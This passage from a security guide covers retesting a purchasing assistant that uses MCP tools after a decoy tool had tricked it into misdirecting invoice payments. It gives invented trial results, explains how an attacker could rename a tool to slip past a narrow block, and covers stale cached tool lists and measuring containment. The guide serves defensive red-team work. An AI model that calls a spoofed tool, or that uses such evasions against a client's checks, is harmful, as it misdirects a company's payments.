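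The red team can test a scanner with three harmless inputs. A standard test file, which malware scanner vendors have agreed to detect, shows whether the scanner is running. Scanning the company's approved tools shows how many false alarms staff will have to handle. The inert decoy should pass a malware scan, and the team should record this as a limit of the scanner that another control has to cover.

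### Retesting the purchasing assistant

Suppose the developer adds provider binding and a list of permitted tools for each server. The decoy stays on the tool list the model receives, but the client refuses any call to it. The team then runs 200 new trials, using five new decoy names with each of the ten payment requests, in both list positions and on both models. The results of these trials are invented, like those of the first exercise.

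| Outcome | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the decoy | 30 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Call reached the decoy | 30 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Assistant paid the invoice correctly | 161 of 200 | 184 of 200 |
| Assistant gave up after the client refused a call | Not applicable | 7 of 200 |
| Payment failed for another reason | 9 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

If the true rate of wrong calls were still 15%, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent trials would be less than one in a trillion, so the fix clearly worked under these conditions. But the 95% upper bound on that rate, by the zero-failure formula, is still about 1.5%. For any one of the new names, with 40 trials each, it is about 7%.

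Across the 200 trials, the model tried to call the decoy only 28 times, so the client's refusal was tested only on those calls. The client refused all of them. If the calls are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the share of attempted calls that could get through is about 10%. If the client follows a fixed rule, the team learns more by changing the circumstances than by repeating the same call. It can give the decoy the same name as the approved tool, copy the finance server's declared name, or disconnect the verification service. A script can send these calls directly, without waiting for the model to make a mistake.

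A retest needs new tool names because a developer can pass the old test with a narrow fix. Blocking the exact name `pay_supplier_invoice` would stop all 30 of the original wrong calls, but an attacker could get around the block by renaming the tool `settle_supplier_balance`. The team should keep the original name in the test set to catch the old problem if it returns, and add names that the developer hasn't seen. After the developer has worked with those names, the team needs new ones for the next retest.

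The team still has to measure correct payments, because disconnecting the timber supplier would also have prevented every call to the decoy. In the invented retest, correct payments rose to 92%, above the pass mark but below the 95% in the comparison run without a decoy. The team also has to test the supplier's legitimate tools. Suppose 97 of 100 price and delivery requests worked before the fix but only 71 worked after it, because the supplier had renamed its delivery tool since the developer wrote the list. The fix would fail its test until somebody reviewed the new name, even though no money was misdirected.

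The client could prevent failures like the seven abandoned payments by removing unapproved tools from the list before passing it to the model. The model would then never call one and have to recover from a refusal. However, ordinary trials would no longer test the refusal, because the model couldn't choose the decoy. The team would need the script's direct calls to check whether the refusal still works when the filter fails.

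Data stored before a repair can distort the retest. MCP servers now attach a lifetime to their tool lists, and clients may store the lists to avoid repeated requests. The lifetime in the specification's sample response is five minutes, so a trial that starts too soon after a repair may use the old list. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* also warns that a host may try to call a tool that is no longer available but still appears in the conversation history. Most trials should start with empty memory and a fresh list, but the team should also continue a few conversations that began before the repair, because employees will do the same.

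The first exercise didn't measure containment, so the team would need to test it in a session with real staff. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a third-party summary of the Cloud Security Alliance guide, includes time to containment and the number of undetected malicious actions among its suggested measures. The furniture maker could start a clock when the decoy receives its first call and stop it when someone disconnects the server. For this session, the team would switch off the new refusal in the isolated copy, because otherwise the decoy would never receive a call.

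A pass applies only to the system that the team tested. A new model may choose different tools, and a client update may reset a permission or change how the resolver handles names. Adding a tool to the list, even a genuine one, may also change which tool the model chooses. The team should retest after any of these changes. To limit the work, it can run the scripted calls every time and the full 200 trials only when the model or the client's handling of tools changes.

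The company can't depend on servers to announce their changes. MCP recommends that a server which supports change notices send one when its tools change, but a dishonest supplier can choose not to send one. Even when a notice is sent, only subscribed clients receive it. The furniture maker's client should therefore request each tool list again at regular intervals, using the assistant's credentials, and compare its fingerprint with the approved one. If they differ, the client can block the changed tools until someone has reviewed them and they have passed the retest.
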